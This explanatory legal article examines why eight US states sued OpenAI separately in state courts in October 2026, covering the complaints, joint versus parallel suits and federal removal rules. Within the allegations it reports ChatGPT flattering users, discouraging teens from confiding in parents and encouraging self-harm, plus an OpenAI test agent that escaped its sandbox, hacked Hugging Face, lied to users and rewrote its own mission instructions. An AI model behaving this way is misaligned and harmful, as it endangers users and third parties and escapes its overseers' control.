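# Why eight US states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts in October 2026

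## The eight suits filed on October 14, 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. They accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it was harming children and adults. The attorneys general coordinated the suits, announced them on the same day and share lawyers, but each filed a separate case in a court of their own state. OpenAI therefore has to answer much the same accusation in eight courts, under eight states' laws.

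An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue in the state's name. Voters elect the attorney general in all eight states. The suits rely mainly on consumer protection statutes, which are state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. A customer who sues has to prove her own injury, but an attorney general enforcing one of these statutes sues for the public and usually doesn't have to show that any particular customer believed a false claim and was harmed by it. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, saying that Iowa law lets her step in "on behalf of the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt."

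The main remedies a state can seek in such a case are civil penalties and injunctions. A civil penalty is money the defendant pays the state for breaking the law, usually up to a maximum for each violation. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The eight states want both, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Arkansas, for instance, is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on the testing of advanced models, Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*.

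The eight cases are parallel suits, meaning that the states planned them together but filed them as separate lawsuits against the same defendant in different courts. The states could instead have filed a joint action, which is one lawsuit in one court with several states as plaintiffs.

### The courts and the attorneys general

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list the court for each suit.

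| State | Attorney general | Party | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Kris Mayes | Democrat | Maricopa County Superior Court |
| Arkansas | Tim Griffin | Republican | Faulkner County Circuit Court (case 23CV-26-2984) |
| Idaho | Raúl Labrador | Republican | Ada County District Court |
| Iowa | Brenna Bird | Republican | Polk County District Court |
| Kansas | Kris Kobach | Republican | Shawnee County District Court |
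| Montana | Austin Knudsen | Republican | Lewis and Clark County District Court |
| Nebraska | Mike Hilgers | Republican | Buffalo County District Court |
| West Virginia | J.B. McCuskey | Republican | Mason County Circuit Court |

Florida had filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same week as the eight states. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state suits in the United States. Other states have since sued, including Texas, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

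### What the states allege

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, called a petition in Iowa, which sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove. Everything below is therefore an allegation, except for a hacking incident in July that OpenAI has admitted.

The main charge is deception. To prove it, a state has to compare what the company told people with what was true. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the complaints, the states say that OpenAI created a false impression of safety. They point to its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, and to a pledge they say it never fulfilled, to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. They also cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, which they read as an assurance to parents. Finally, they dispute the broader claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable," an argument that applies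 to adult users as well as children.

The states allege that ChatGPT promoted or assisted suicide and violence, or failed to discourage them, and that it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia and delusions. They also allege poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking, but they focus on physical harm. Some of this material is secondhand. Opsahl notes that Iowa's petition cites other lawsuits, including one by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide and one by parents who say it told their teenage son, who died, that a combination of drugs was safe. If OpenAI disputes those accounts, Iowa will have to prove them or find other evidence, because the families' complaints don't prove anything by themselves.

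The states then need to tie the harms to what OpenAI knew and chose to do. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders, arguing that their warnings should have made the dangers plain to the company. The states also allege that users can easily get around some of the guardrails and that OpenAI rushed out successive models with too little safety testing.

Some OpenAI models have shown sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them, and ChatGPT imitates human feeling. The states also allege that OpenAI designed both traits deliberately, to keep people using the product and make them depend on it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends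 or the authorities what they have shared.

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. Montana brings part of this claim under its privacy law. Bernard and Hendrix see the same strategy that states used against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

The remaining allegation is an odder fit for a consumer case. It concerns agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced in August that Bird and the attorneys general of 14 other states were demanding an explanation. According to their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), OpenAI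 ran the agent in a test environment "without production classifiers," the filters meant to stop a model from attempting high-risk hacking, and did not confirm that the environment was sealed off. The letter says the agent then exploited a software vulnerability, got out and reached the internet.

In the October suits, the states allege that rogue models hacked into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new mission instructions, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

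The states brought consumer protection claims over an escaped test agent, although the agent's victim was a company that was not the one buying the product. According to the same story, they allege that OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company was undermining safety for profit. Under that theory, the wrong is the deception of ordinary users, and the hack is evidence about the testing. Iowa also brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's lawyers used the strongest language, writing of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse," but a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled Idaho consumers without deciding whether that threat is plausible.

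### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's fullest response appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer. The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and promised to keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails and parental controls.

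OpenAI gave the Associated Press more detail, Levy reports. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission. The version for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit material. OpenAI said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that on average they spend under 15 minutes a day on it.

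Those figures are a weak response to the accusation. The states' worst examples concern vulnerable people, and an average across all teenage users can stay low regardless of what happens to a few heavy users. A parental permission rule is also a weak defense against the states' claim that OpenAI fails to check who its young users are.

The August changes could matter more. The Associated Press story in Fortune raises the possibility that all the allegations date from before ChatGPT for Teens. If the new safeguards work, OpenAI can argue that a court has less left to order. That argument would be weaker against a demand for penalties, which punish past conduct. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict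 the chatbot to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product.

OpenAI said less about the agents. It told the Associated Press that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. It also objected to being singled out, with spokesperson Drew Pusateri saying the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." OpenAI made these statements to the press, and its legal defenses may be quite different.

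### How closely the states worked together

The attorneys general coordinated the suits openly. Bird announced hers at the Iowa Capitol with Kobach, Hilgers and McCuskey beside her, and the other four states filed on the same day. At the event, Bird quoted an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. She replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that." Kobach, who had driven three and a half hours to attend, said that attorneys general often coordinate litigation, as in the opioid and tobacco cases, but rarely travel to announce a suit together.

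Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits were coordinated, that the states share counsel and that "large identical passages appear in the lawsuits." Matthew Bergman, the lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, told the Associated Press that this was the most significant coordinated action states had ever taken against an AI company. His organization represents plaintiffs against technology companies, so he is not a neutral judge of the action's importance, but the number of states supports his claim as far as OpenAI is concerned.

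The shared drafting is visible in the announcements from Nebraska's Republican attorney general, Hilgers, and Arizona's Democratic one, Mayes. KVSH, a radio station in Valentine, Nebraska, ran what reads like Hilgers's press release under the title *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). It opens by announcing a lawsuit against OpenAI "for Deceiving Nebraskans about the Safety of ChatGPT." The full title of the Arizona Attorney General's release, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, ends with the words "for Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT."

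Whole sentences describing the Nebraska and West Virginia suits closely resemble each other. Hilgers is suing OpenAI for "hurting Nebraska children, deceiving parents, and violating" three Nebraska statutes, which the text names. *McCuskey, other AGs sue OpenAI for deceiving about safety* (Dickerson, 2026) describes McCuskey as suing for "endangering West Virginia children, deceiving parents and violating state consumer protection laws." The Nebraska text then calls ChatGPT a danger to "vulnerable users, like children, including coaching users to commit suicide." *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws* (Schulz, 2026) summarizes the West Virginia suit with the same ten words in the same order. Both states accuse OpenAI of "misleading the public into believing" that ChatGPT puts safety first. The Nebraska wording is "a safe tool that puts safety first," and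 the West Virginia wording is "a tool that puts safety first."

The complaints contain identical passages and the states shared counsel, so they probably worked from a common draft. Their matching announcements are weaker evidence, because press officers often borrow from one another. The states adapted the draft: Iowa included a separate count on agents, Montana included a privacy claim, and Nebraska sued partly under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act.

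### The reasons the attorneys general gave

Two of the eight attorneys general, Bird and Hilgers, explained at the Iowa Capitol why the states sued separately even though they had drafted and announced the suits together.

Bird said the states filed separately so that each attorney general could sue under his or her own state's statutes, including its consumer fraud act. Her authority to act for injured Iowans comes from an Iowa statute, she said, and "that is why we file it in our state court." In the same answer she said that there is "power in numbers" against a company as large as OpenAI, so she evidently wanted the states to act as a group, but without a joint lawsuit.

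Bird's point explains why there are eight sets of legal claims, but it does not show that they had to be filed in eight courts. Several states can each plead their own consumer protection statute in one joint action, and most of the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 did so in a single federal case.

Hilgers said he wanted "Nebraska parents" to sit "on a Nebraska jury," decide what the harm in Nebraska was, and hold OpenAI liable for it. That does require a separate case, because a joint action in another state could not give him a Nebraska jury.

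Kobach and McCuskey explained why states should sue at all, but their arguments would support a joint action equally well. Kobach said Congress had held hearings for more than a year and members had submitted over 150 bills, most of which had not received even a committee vote. He called waiting for a national solution "foolish" and argued that many in Congress were unwilling to restrain AI companies. McCuskey said the suits were not an attack on AI, which he expects to cure cancer and help the military, but that it "can't hurt our children."

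In press coverage of the Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana suits, Mayes, Griffin, Labrador and Knudsen give no reason for filing separately. To explain the litigation as a whole, Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's August settlement with the states, which the Associated Press put at $18 billion, may have "whetted the appetite" of attorneys general for taking on big technology companies. This is the commentators' inference, and in Opsahl's account of the Iowa event, none of the four attorneys general offered it as a reason.

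## Joint actions, parallel suits and shared investigations

Bird and Hilgers both described separate filing as a choice the states had made over suing as a group. A group lawsuit was probably possible, but only on terms the eight states had good reason to dislike.

A state attorney general can sue a national company alone or work with other states. The states can file one lawsuit together (a joint action), file separate but coordinated lawsuits (parallel suits), or gather evidence together and decide later whether to sue (a multistate investigation).

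In each of these arrangements, an attorney general represents only one state. New York can't give up Nebraska's claims, so each state decides for itself whether to settle. The arrangements differ in who runs the case, how many judges decide it, and how awkward it is for one state to act separately from the others.

When a state sues alone, its attorney general chooses the court, the claims, the defendants and the filing date, and can settle without asking anyone. The state's own law normally applies. The state also pays the whole cost and faces the company's lawyers by itself.

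In a joint action, the states sign one complaint and appear before one judge. Each state usually pleads its own consumer protection statute, so the judge may have to apply thirty versions of roughly the same rule. The states can also add a shared federal claim. A few lead states tend to do most of the drafting and bargaining. The company can hand over its documents and have its executives testify just once. A state that dislikes the group's strategy can settle early or withdraw, but while it remains, it must follow the group's schedule and accept the rulings of a judge who may sit far away.

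In parallel suits, each attorney general controls a separate case under their own state's law and can settle it while the others continue. The states can still share lawyers, experts and drafts. But no single state judge has power over all eight of the October cases, so two courts can reach opposite conclusions about the same paragraph.

State consumer protection statutes generally let attorneys general demand records before they sue, so a multistate investigation doesn't need a court unless the company fights a demand. According to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, one attorney general usually coordinates, the member states pool what they learn, and a single subpoena produces evidence for all of them. Each state then decides whether that evidence shows a breach of its own law and, if the company offers a settlement, whether to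 sign. In November 2022, for example, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million to end an investigation into its location tracking. If talks fail, the states can sue in any of the ways above.

The August letter from Bird and 14 other attorneys general was weaker than any of these, because a letter alone can't force a company to produce anything.

### Meta in 2023 and TikTok in 2024

States used several of these forms against Meta. In November 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Forty-two attorneys general sued on October 24, 2023. Thirty-three of them filed one joint complaint in the federal court for the Northern District of California, Meta's home district. Florida filed its own case in a federal court in Florida. Seven other states and the District of Columbia filed in their own courts.

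The joint complaint combined claims under the states' consumer protection statutes with a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). This 1998 federal law restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13 and generally requires a parent's consent. Congress allowed state attorneys general to enforce COPPA only in federal court, so the joint complaint had to be filed there. A federal court hearing a federal claim can usually also hear state-law claims that arise from the same facts, which is called supplemental jurisdiction. This allowed a single federal judge in Oakland to preside over consumer protection claims from dozens of states.

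Five of the eight states now suing OpenAI took part in that joint action: Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. Mayes, Labrador, Kobach and Hilgers were already in office at the time, so those four had no general objection to joint actions or to federal court, whatever their reasons for suing OpenAI separately. Arkansas had sued Meta separately in an Arkansas court in March 2023, seven months before the others.

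The TikTok litigation is the closest precedent for the OpenAI suits. On October 8, 2024, 13 states and the District of Columbia sued TikTok, each in its own courts and under its own consumer protection law. New York and California led the group, which included attorneys general of both parties. The suits made much the same allegations, that TikTok had built its app to hook young users and had misled the public about its safety. Like the Meta group, these attorneys general had started with a shared investigation, announced in March 2022.

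The attorneys general suing TikTok may have filed separately, rather than in one federal complaint as most of the Meta group had, because COPPA was no longer available to them. In August 2024 the Justice Department had sued TikTok under COPPA on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. While such a case is pending, the act bars a state from starting its own COPPA case against the same defendant for violating the same rule. The states would have needed some other federal claim to bring a joint case in federal court. This is an inference from the dates and the statute, and the attorneys general may simply have preferred their own courts.

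The OpenAI suits differ from the TikTok precedent in their plaintiffs, timing and evidence. None of the eight states was in the October 2024 group, and Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska had already sued TikTok on their own. The TikTok group sued about two and a half years after announcing its investigation, which gave it enough time to collect and study TikTok's internal records. The eight states sued OpenAI only four months after news broke of a multistate investigation into the company. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states rely on whistleblowers, other insiders and OpenAI's own admissions, all of which a state can find without a subpoena.

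### The other state suits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his suit on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman as defendants. Florida's deceptive practices act allows a court to hold a corporate officer personally liable for deception he directed or knowingly permitted, theinnovationattorney explains.

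Uthmeier's case goes beyond deception. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, he wants the court to find that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the community at large. He also argues that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida consumers, and he wants an order barring the company from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out.

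For children under 13, that last demand overlaps with COPPA, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). Uthmeier could therefore have considered a COPPA claim in federal court, but OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* reports that he sued only under Florida law. So a state can ask its own court for protections much like the federal ones without making a federal claim.

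Uthmeier is also running a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Florida had no partners in its civil case. If it had, it might have needed to consider how the criminal investigation would affect them.

Texas sued on October 23, nine days after the eight states. Attorney General Ken Paxton filed in Collin County district court and, like Uthmeier, named Altman as a defendant. He sued under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the state's children's online safety law, the SCOPE Act, with one count under each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). He wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026).

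Paxton's allegations would have fitted easily into the October filings. He says that ChatGPT promotes self-harm while OpenAI advertises it as safe, that it "functions unreliably," and that it pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust. But he sued alone, eleven days before an election in which he was running for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, backed his campaign. This journalist's account of the political context doesn't establish Paxton's motive, but it does show a practical attraction of suing alone, since a single official can choose when to file.

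California followed on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened his own investigation after the July attack on Hugging Face. Bonta made that attack the center of his case. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, that it lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

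Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. In the eight October suits, the hack is mainly evidence that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety testing. The nuisance claim also lets Bonta argue that the testing endangered the public, whether or not OpenAI deceived anyone.

After the October filings, Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts, Florida's and those of the eight states, that would consider many of the same claims in parallel. Adding Texas and California brings the total to eleven, though California's case is much narrower.

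### The 42-state investigation

The largest group of states acting on OpenAI has not filed a lawsuit. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI received a broad subpoena from a coalition of attorneys general on June 12, 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general issued the subpoena, which suggests that New York leads the group. The Next Web counts 42 attorneys general in the coalition.

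The subpoena covers advertising, how OpenAI attracts and keeps users, consumer and health data, children and older users, deep-learning models, and company policies. Theinnovationattorney also lists sycophancy. The eight states' complaints cover many of the same subjects. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing four days before the subpoena arrived, and The Next Web expects that it will have to disclose the investigation to investors.

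OpenAI declined to say which states belong to this group, and coverage of the October suits doesn't identify any of the eight as members.

If all 42 members of the investigation are states, only eight states are outside it. Those would be the same eight that sued in October only if every other state had joined, including Florida, which had already sued by the time the investigation became public. That is possible but unlikely. However, counts of "state attorneys general" often include the District of Columbia and sometimes the territories. The 42 who sued Meta included the District. If the OpenAI group includes the District and all five territories with attorneys general, as many as 14 states could be outside it. So some of the eight are probably in the investigation, but this is unconfirmed for any particular state.

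Membership would not have stopped a state from suing. The Meta and TikTok investigations both ended with states suing separately, and a shared investigation does not in itself oblige its members to wait for one another. But members may have access to records that OpenAI produces under the subpoena, subject to any confidentiality terms they agreed on with the company, while a state outside the group would normally have to request the same records in its own lawsuit.

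### Whether the eight could have filed a joint action

Federal court is the obvious place for a joint action because no state has to sue in another state's courts. But federal courts can hear only the kinds of cases that the Constitution and Congress assign to them. For ordinary civil suits, the two main kinds are cases that arise under federal law and disputes between citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake.

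A state can't sue in federal court on the ground that it and the defendant are citizens of different states, because the Supreme Court held in *Postal Telegraph Cable Co. v. Alabama* (1894) that a state is not a citizen of any state. A Nebraskan with a large enough claim against a California company can sue on that ground, but Nebraska can't, even if it makes the same accusation. A state with no claim under federal law therefore generally can't sue in the federal trial courts.

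Available reporting suggests that the eight complaints contain only state-law claims. The states accuse OpenAI of violating state consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). According to KVSH, Hilgers invokes three Nebraska statutes, two general ones on consumer protection and deceptive trade and the state's design code for children's online services. Mayes also brought Arizona's case under state law, according to Filips' *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (2026), and Bernard and Hendrix describe a state-law privacy claim in Montana's suit.

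The choice of state courts also makes it very likely that none of the eight states pleads a federal claim. The most obvious federal claim would be under COPPA, since the states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can bring that claim only in federal court, so an attorney general who wanted to bring it would not have filed in Polk County, Iowa. Without a federal claim, the states could not have taken the same set of claims to a federal trial court together.

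The Constitution also allows a state to take a case against a citizen of another state directly to the Supreme Court, but the Court seldom agrees to hear one. In *Ohio v. Wyandotte Chemicals* (1971), it turned away Ohio's suit against companies that Ohio accused of polluting Lake Erie with mercury, partly because the justices thought the Court was poorly suited to sorting out complicated local facts. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), it refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties under Wisconsin law from a Louisiana insurer. The eight states suing OpenAI were also seeking civil penalties, so they would have had little hope of getting the Court to hear their cases.

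The remaining option was a joint action in one state's court. Seven of the eight attorneys general would have had to argue their own states' statutes before another state's judge, and only one could have had the home-state jury that Hilgers wanted. Judges do apply other states' laws, so this option was unattractive rather than impossible.

A more serious obstacle is the limit on the court's power over OpenAI. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), people from many states had sued together in California over a blood-thinning drug. The Supreme Court ruled that the California court could not hear the claims of those who lived elsewhere and had not bought the drug or been harmed by it in California, because the company was not at home there. OpenAI could make the same objection if Nebraska brought claims about Nebraskans to an Iowa court. The company could waive the objection, but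 it would have little reason to help the states sue it together.

The objection would not work in a state where OpenAI is at home, which generally means where it is headquartered or incorporated. For OpenAI those states are California and Delaware, and neither is among the eight. All eight attorneys general would have had to sue outside their own states, in a court none of them would naturally choose. In California they might also have ended up alongside private plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of the private suits against OpenAI in California's state courts are already part of one coordinated proceeding.

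OpenAI could also have objected to penalties, because courts in one state have traditionally refused to enforce another state's penal laws. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court said the test is whether a law punishes an offense against the public or compensates an injured person. A civil penalty paid to the state looks more like punishment. Whether a modern court would apply that rule to a consumer protection case is uncertain, but the states would have had to litigate the point before getting any money. They avoid it by suing in their own courts.

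The practical way to file jointly was to add a COPPA claim and sue in federal court, with the state-law claims included, as most of the states had done against Meta. The eight already had an allegation about children's data to build on. But COPPA applies only if a service is directed at children under 13 or its operator actually knows that a user is that young. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, so it would probably have disputed both points. The act also doesn't cover the older teenagers and adults whom much of the states' case concerns.

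A joint action would therefore have rested on a claim that covered only a small part of what the states accuse OpenAI of. A judge who dismissed that claim early could have dismissed the state-law claims too, leaving the states to start again in their own courts. Even if the COPPA claim survived, a federal judge may decline to hear state-law claims that substantially outweigh the federal one. The judge in the Meta case was willing to hear a large group of state-law claims, but the eight states could not count on the same treatment.

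Pleading COPPA would also have meant giving up state court, and a defendant can generally move a case to federal court if it contains a federal claim. An attorney general who wants a local judge and jury therefore has a strong reason to plead only state law. Uthmeier, Paxton and Bonta, who had no partners to consider, also relied on state law alone.

Bird said she filed in an Iowa court because she was enforcing an Iowa law, which fits the claims she brought. But the states also chose which claims to bring. Five of them had joined the federal case against Meta, which included a COPPA claim, yet they sued OpenAI in their own courts under state law alone.

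## Keeping the cases in state court

Pleading only state law makes a case harder to move to federal court, but a defendant can still try. OpenAI tried in Florida's case and lost in September 2026, about five weeks before the eight states sued. That ruling doesn't bind the judges in the eight cases, but most of the older law also favors the states.

### How removal works

Removal lets a defendant move a case from state court to federal court without asking permission. OpenAI would file a notice in the federal trial court for the area where the state sued. The notice has to explain why that court has jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to hear the case. OpenAI would also give a copy to the state court, whose judge would then have to stop work on the case unless a federal judge sent it back.

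A defendant has 30 days to file the notice after being served, or formally given the complaint, so the deadline can fall more than 30 days after the plaintiff filed the suit. OpenAI removed Florida's suit on July 2, 31 days after Uthmeier filed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The pipeline company Enbridge removed a suit by Michigan's attorney general more than two years after receiving it, and the Supreme Court held in *Enbridge Energy v. Michigan* (2026) that judges could not excuse the delay on grounds of fairness. A new 30 days begins if a case becomes removable later, for instance because the state adds a federal claim.

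The state can ask the federal judge to send the case back by filing a motion to remand. It has 30 days to object to a procedural mistake, such as a late notice, but it can object at any time that the court lacks jurisdiction. The defendant then has to show that jurisdiction exists. If the defendant had no objectively reasonable basis for removing the case, the judge can make it pay the state's legal costs. Florida asked for its costs in July, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Defendants often don't have to pay the other side's costs when a removal fails, though. Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded* reports that OpenAI avoided paying when a radio host's suit went back to a Georgia court.

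A remand order is usually final, even if the judge got the law wrong, because Congress barred most appeals from such orders. It made an exception for defendants who say they were acting under a federal officer. It also let appeals courts choose to review remands under the Class Action Fairness Act, a 2005 law that brought more large class actions into federal court. In *BP v. Baltimore* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who relies partly on the federal-officer ground can appeal the whole remand order, including the parts about other grounds. Companies therefore have a reason to include a federal-officer argument even when it is weak. By contrast, a state that loses its motion to remand normally has to litigate the entire case in federal court before it can appeal.

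If an attorney general served OpenAI on October 14, the day of filing, the company's 30 days to remove the case ended on November 13. Later service would have made the deadline later. There is no sign in press coverage up to early December that OpenAI removed any of the eight cases, but this is weak evidence because reporters often miss routine court filings.

### What OpenAI would gain in federal court

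The main attraction of federal court is multidistrict litigation, in which a panel of seven federal judges groups similar federal cases before one judge for the stages before trial. That judge supervises the exchange of documents and the questioning of witnesses, and rules on motions. Any surviving cases then return to their original districts for trial.

The panel has no power over cases in state courts, and no other body can group cases from different states' courts. Unless OpenAI gets the eight cases into federal court, they will stay before eight judges, who can cooperate informally but don't have to. OpenAI could face eight schedules and eight sets of demands for the same emails.

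Removal would send each suit to a federal judge in the state that filed it, and OpenAI would then have to ask the panel to group the cases. The panel can transfer them while motions to remand are still pending, so a single judge, possibly in California, could decide whether all eight return to state court. A defendant with a doubtful argument for federal jurisdiction might well prefer to present it to one judge, who could accept it for every case, rather than to eight.

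OpenAI already faces a federal case that could form the core of such a group. Bernard and Hendrix report that on October 13, the day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in the Northern District of California over children's data. The states make similar allegations about data, although most of their case concerns safety.

A state can lose control over where its case is heard, as Florida did in its earlier suit against Meta. The panel moved that 2023 case from a federal court in Florida to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who already had the joint action. Florida later asked her to return the case for trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*, she ruled in November 2024 that the Florida court lacked jurisdiction because COPPA, the children's privacy law, generally requires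 suits to be filed where the defendant is located. She rejected Florida's argument based on a Meta subsidiary incorporated in the state and said Florida would have to refile somewhere appropriate, such as the Northern District of California.

On her reading of the law, a COPPA claim against OpenAI would probably belong in California too. The eight attorneys general would then have risked having their cases moved out of their home states as well as out of state court. In 2022 Congress protected states that bring federal antitrust suits from this kind of transfer, but it has not done the same for consumer protection cases.

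Grouping the cases also has some advantages for states, which could share the cost of pretrial work under one judge. But a state that keeps its case in its own courts doesn't have to wait for the others. New Mexico kept its case against Meta out of federal court, and in August 2026 it won a $567 million order to repair the harm, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Whether consumers are the real plaintiffs

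A state is not a citizen of any state, so a defendant normally can't move a state's lawsuit to federal court on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. Companies have tried to get around this by arguing that the attorney general is a plaintiff in name only. If a state demands restitution, meaning money returned to customers, they say the real plaintiffs are the customers, who do have state citizenship.

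Some public statements about the OpenAI suits would help the company make this argument. Bird said she was acting for injured Iowans. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the four states' attorneys general said they wanted to vindicate the rights of people affected by OpenAI's conduct. But the attorneys general also asked for orders enforcing state law and stopping dangerous activities. Civil penalties go to the state, and an injunction protects future users as well as those already harmed.

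Most federal appeals courts look at the complaint as a whole and ask whether the state has a genuine interest of its own in the case. In *Nevada v. Bank of America* (2012), Nevada accused the bank of deceiving homeowners who wanted easier mortgage terms, and asked for restitution as well as penalties. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona, Idaho, Montana and other western states, ruled that Nevada was the real plaintiff because the state had an interest in protecting its housing market and residents. The request for restitution didn't change that.

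OpenAI would also have to meet the $75,000 minimum for such disputes. If individual ChatGPT users were the real plaintiffs, OpenAI generally could not add their small claims together to reach it. A family alleging a wrongful death might meet the minimum, but a customer seeking a refund of a few months' subscription fees would not.

The Class Action Fairness Act partly removes that problem. It lets defendants move a large class action to federal court if the claims total more than $5 million and at least one plaintiff and one defendant are from different states. It also covers a "mass action," in which 100 or more people propose to try their claims for money together. Companies argued that a state suing on behalf of thousands of consumers had in effect brought a mass action.

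The Supreme Court rejected the mass-action version of this argument in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014). Mississippi had sued makers of LCD screens for fixing prices and wanted restitution for its residents' purchases. The companies said that the real plaintiffs were these residents, who numbered far more than 100. The Court unanimously disagreed, because only those who bring the case count toward the statute's 100, and Mississippi was the only plaintiff. So even if Nebraska sues for refunds for every ChatGPT subscriber in the state, its suit has one plaintiff for this purpose.

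*AU Optronics* did not decide whether a state's suit could be a class action, but appeals courts have. Under the act, a class action is a suit filed under the federal class action rule or a similar state rule, in which a representative sues for a group of people in the same position. An attorney general doesn't have to be a deceived customer or get a judge's approval to represent those who were. The Fourth Circuit relied on this difference in *West Virginia ex rel. McGraw v. CVS Pharmacy* (2011), when it sent a consumer suit by West Virginia's attorney general back to state court. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas, Iowa and Nebraska, also refused to treat an attorney general's consumer suit as a class action in *Minnesota v. American Petroleum Institute* (2023).

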